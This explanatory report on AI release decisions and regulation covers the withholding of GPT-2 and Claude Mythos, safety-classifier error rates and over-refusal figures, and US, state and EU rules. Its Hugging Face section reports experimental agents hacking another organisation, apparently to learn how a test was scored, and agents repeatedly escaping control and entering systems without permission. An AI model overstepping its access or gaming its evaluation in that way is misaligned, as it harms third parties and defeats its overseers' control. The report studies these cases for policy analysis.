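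Gailmard and colleagues would borrow another tool from medicine, *adverse event reporting*, in which companies and users report harm and near misses to the government. They would at first require reports only for a narrow list of severe events and keep the rest voluntary, so that poor-quality reports don't overwhelm officials. This should work well for faults that cause small accidents before large ones. It would do little against a model whose first serious failure was a catastrophe, or one that anybody could download, since a company can't recall those copies the way a drugmaker can recall pills.

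In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wants outside experts to test powerful AI models before release, much as aviation regulators check planes. But he fears that drug regulators, who typically take seven or eight years to review a new treatment, will delay medicines that AI helps discover. The two positions are consistent if a bad model could harm millions of people, while a bad drug harms thousands.

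### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have sometimes announced a model and then held it back because they thought it too dangerous to release. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, a program that wrote fluent paragraphs, and Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

| | GPT-2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| What the company feared | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Attacks on software that people everywhere use |
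| Who got access first | The public got a small version, and a few research groups studied larger ones | Large technology companies, a bank and more than 40 other organisations |
| Time until a comparable public release | Nearly nine months | Nine weeks, with safeguards added |
| Who went without | Outside researchers and small developers | Smaller companies, most independent security researchers and the general public |

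OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 while it watched for misuse. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released the original full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is easier to judge than most precautions because a copy was available. Anyone could download this equivalent model for more than two months while OpenAI held back its own, and no wave of fake news followed. Withholding the original therefore probably prevented very little harm. The false alarm also did little damage, since few people had a use for GPT-2 beyond research. The broader fear of machine-written scams and propaganda proved sound only for later, much better models.

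The evidence of danger was stronger for Mythos. OpenAI had only predicted that people would misuse GPT-2, whereas Mythos had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted Anthropic's argument that the industry needed time to prepare. InfoQ (2026) reports that Reddit commenters were more suspicious and asked whether this was marketing, as some had thought of GPT-2. Software companies could at least check the flaws for themselves.

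Anthropic gave access to the model through Project Glasswing. It lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, all of which were American. It also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic paid for the members' access and published a 244-page description of the model, which it had not announced plans to sell.

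The benefits extended far beyond the members, because everyone who installs a Microsoft or Apple update is safer when it repairs a flaw. But a hospital with its own ageing software could not use the model to search for flaws, and it would have been as exposed as anyone if attackers had obtained a similar model. JPMorganChase could examine its systems before many rival banks could. One company chose who received this protection, and those it left out could not appeal.

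Nobody can say how many attacks the nine weeks prevented. No independent team published a copy of Mythos during that time, as Gokaslan and Cohen had done with GPT-2, so there is no comparison from which to estimate the number.

### One model, two levels of access

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its next model. It released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological questions, and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, to organisations that already had access to the preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient.

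The company still sells its best model this way. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, are the same underlying model, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos.

Limiting the full version to approved organisations is less wasteful than holding a model back from everyone. A translator or an accountant loses almost nothing, and a large laboratory can get the full version. The restrictions hurt people who do legitimate work in a sensitive field but have no organisation to vouch for them, such as a student or a freelance security researcher. The public bears the risk that somebody inside an approved organisation misuses the unrestricted version.

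### How many innocent requests a safeguard stops

Safeguards on public models usually include automatic filters, called *classifiers*, that check requests and answers for dangerous content. As with warnings about a rival's AI project, most of their alarms are false because real threats are rare.

Suppose 10 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. Per million requests, it stops 9.5 dangerous ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, or about 105 harmless requests for each dangerous one. If each wrongly blocked request wastes $1 of someone's time, stopping a dangerous request costs about $105. That is worth paying if a dangerous request has even a one in a million chance of leading to $1 billion of damage, which is an average loss of $1,000.

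The filter also misses 5% of dangerous requests, and attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who made 14 attempts would probably get at least one through. Companies therefore also have to watch for repeated attempts and close accounts, and both measures will sometimes catch innocent users.

Companies have made their filters more accurate. In January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported that filters against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons work raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* reported a refusal rate of 0.05% for a newer design. With the other assumptions unchanged, the number of innocent requests blocked for each dangerous one would fall from about 400 to about 53. Neither paper's figure covers the filters on Fable 5.2, which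 also have to deal with hacking.

Averages like these don't show who gets blocked. Suppose biologists send 1% of the million requests but receive 90% of the 1,000 wrongful blocks. The filter then blocks 9% of their innocent requests, compared with about 0.01% of everyone else's. A company that looks only at the average may conclude that its filter affects almost nobody, even when it blocks a vaccine researcher several times a day.

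Tests on sensitive but innocent questions do give much higher refusal rates. In *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), security researchers at Meta asked several models borderline cybersecurity questions. Most models refused fewer than 15% of the harmless ones, but one refused about 70%. Those models are now old, and the researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so today's rates may be quite different.

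Biologists and security researchers have complained of blocks on routine work. In September 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that its filters for Claude Sonnet 4.5 might sometimes flag normal content. It let users continue blocked conversations with an older model and let customers in biology and cybersecurity request exemptions. Complaints show where a filter causes problems but not how often, and people who give up on a question may never complain.

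A company has a commercial reason to block fewer harmless requests, because annoyed customers leave. Liability can also give it a reason to catch dangerous requests.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Filters on a public model don't protect against a model the company hasn't released. OpenAI was still testing the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It disclosed the incident on 21 July and later said it had notified other affected organisations.

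OpenAI published a technical report and an independent one it had commissioned. METR, which evaluates AI models, concluded in August that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI was scoring the test. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation, and he sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

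*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of knowingly ignoring obvious warning signs of the threat in the preceding weeks. According to the suit, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents in testing on more than 80 occasions. Bonta also says the company obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

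OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) also reports a spokesman's objection that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. Other companies have had similar incidents, including Anthropic, which has reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission. This makes it less fair to blame OpenAI alone, but also harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

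Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones, repay money that people and organisations lost, and pay up to $2,500 for each violation of the law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The penalties could be trivial or enormous, depending on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for a company that was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If misleading each of 10 million Californians counted as a violation, the total would be $25 billion. State and local government would keep the penalties, so Hugging Face would have to rely on repayment of its losses. An order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than penalties or repayment, because it might protect the next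 potential target.

### Who may stop a release

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

- Staff monitor each model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
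- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives their reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord applies during training as well as after release, so it covers the kind of test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But it creates no legal duty, and only the company developing a model can stop it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but called it only "a start". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of its recommendations and that such controls had not always worked.

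The government also tests some models itself. The commentator Goryachev (2026) writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* that companies can submit a model up to 30 days before release under a voluntary framework from August. The administration has since given frontier companies until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

State laws are binding, but they mainly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows only 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm,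 but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the removal of that ban. Officials in these states can more easily punish a company for hiding a danger than stop it from releasing the model.

Several federal proposals would go further. In September, senators were drafting a bill that would let the government block an unsafe model and let the company challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The bill would also have overridden state AI laws. More than a dozen campaign groups objected to that in a letter published by ARI (2026). They asked Congress to let states add stricter rules and to have the government, not AI companies, set the safety standards. By the end of the month, the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

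By early December, members of Congress had proposed three more bills, the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this requirement would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, so the "voluntary" tests may be harder to refuse than they sound.

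| Arrangement | Who can stop a release | What happens if nobody decides | Who bears the cost of indecision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | The company may release the model | The public, if the model is dangerous |
| State disclosure laws | Mainly the company | The company may release the model | The public, if the model is dangerous |
| Federal power to block | The company or a regulator | The company may release the model | The public, if the model is dangerous |
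| Federal approval before release | The company or a regulator | The model stays off the market | The company and its customers, if the model is safe |

The difference between letting officials block a model and requiring companies to get approval first matters most when a regulator is short of staff. Suppose companies finish 20 advanced models a year and officials have time to examine 15. The other five go on sale unexamined if officials have to act to block them, but are delayed, however safe they are, if companies have to wait for approval. A staff shortage is likely, since the government's AI Safety Institute had a budget of only $10 million in 2024, as Gailmard and colleagues point out.

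Approval would also shift the blame from companies to officials. Like an FDA official, a federal official would gain little from approving a useful model and could lose their career over a dangerous one. Congress could reduce that pressure by making the regulator publish its estimates of the harm from approving dangerous models and from holding back useful ones, as Isakov and colleagues recommend for drugs. Those estimates would include the harm to patients waiting for an AI-designed treatment.

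Anthropic's own proposal would limit the power to block a model to cases of unacceptable risk from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. Amodei also wants protection against political favouritism, which is sensible because an official's decision could cost one company billions of dollars and hand its customers to a rival. But tests tied to a model's release would not have covered the experimental agents that attacked Hugging Face. The campaign groups therefore also asked for independent checks before companies use a model internally.

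### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union has delayed rules for more ordinary dangers. Its AI Act treats some systems as *high-risk*, including many that sort job applicants, score borrowers or mark exams. The rules require developers of these systems to examine the training data for bias, keep technical records and ensure a person can oversee the system. Employers who use such a system have to tell the workers it affects.

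These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For AI built into products such as medical devices and lifts, the date moved by a year, to 2 August 2028. The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards that tell developers how to comply weren't ready, so companies risked spending money on the wrong measures.

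The delay still moves costs from developers to the people these systems judge. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool saves €3 million by not having to comply for another 16 months. If the tool has a flaw that the rules would have exposed, applicants it wrongly rejects lose €20 million in wages over the same period. The rules are then worth having if the chance of a flaw is above 15%. At 10%, postponing them is better on average, because the applicants' expected loss is only €2 million. But the company shares none of the €3 million with the applicants.

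Those applicants are as hard to identify as patients who die waiting for a drug. A rejected applicant seldom learns that software was at fault, so a regulator hears from companies about the cost of the rules and much less from the people the rules would protect. Unseen victims make officials too cautious in drug approval, but here they make it easier for officials to be too lax.

European law still gives these applicants some protection by restricting fully automated decisions and forbidding discrimination, but they have to suspect a problem before they can complain. Some will also go without the new protection for longer than 16 months, because the AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply, but a private employer could buy a hiring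 tool in November 2027 and use it for years without it ever having to meet the new requirements.
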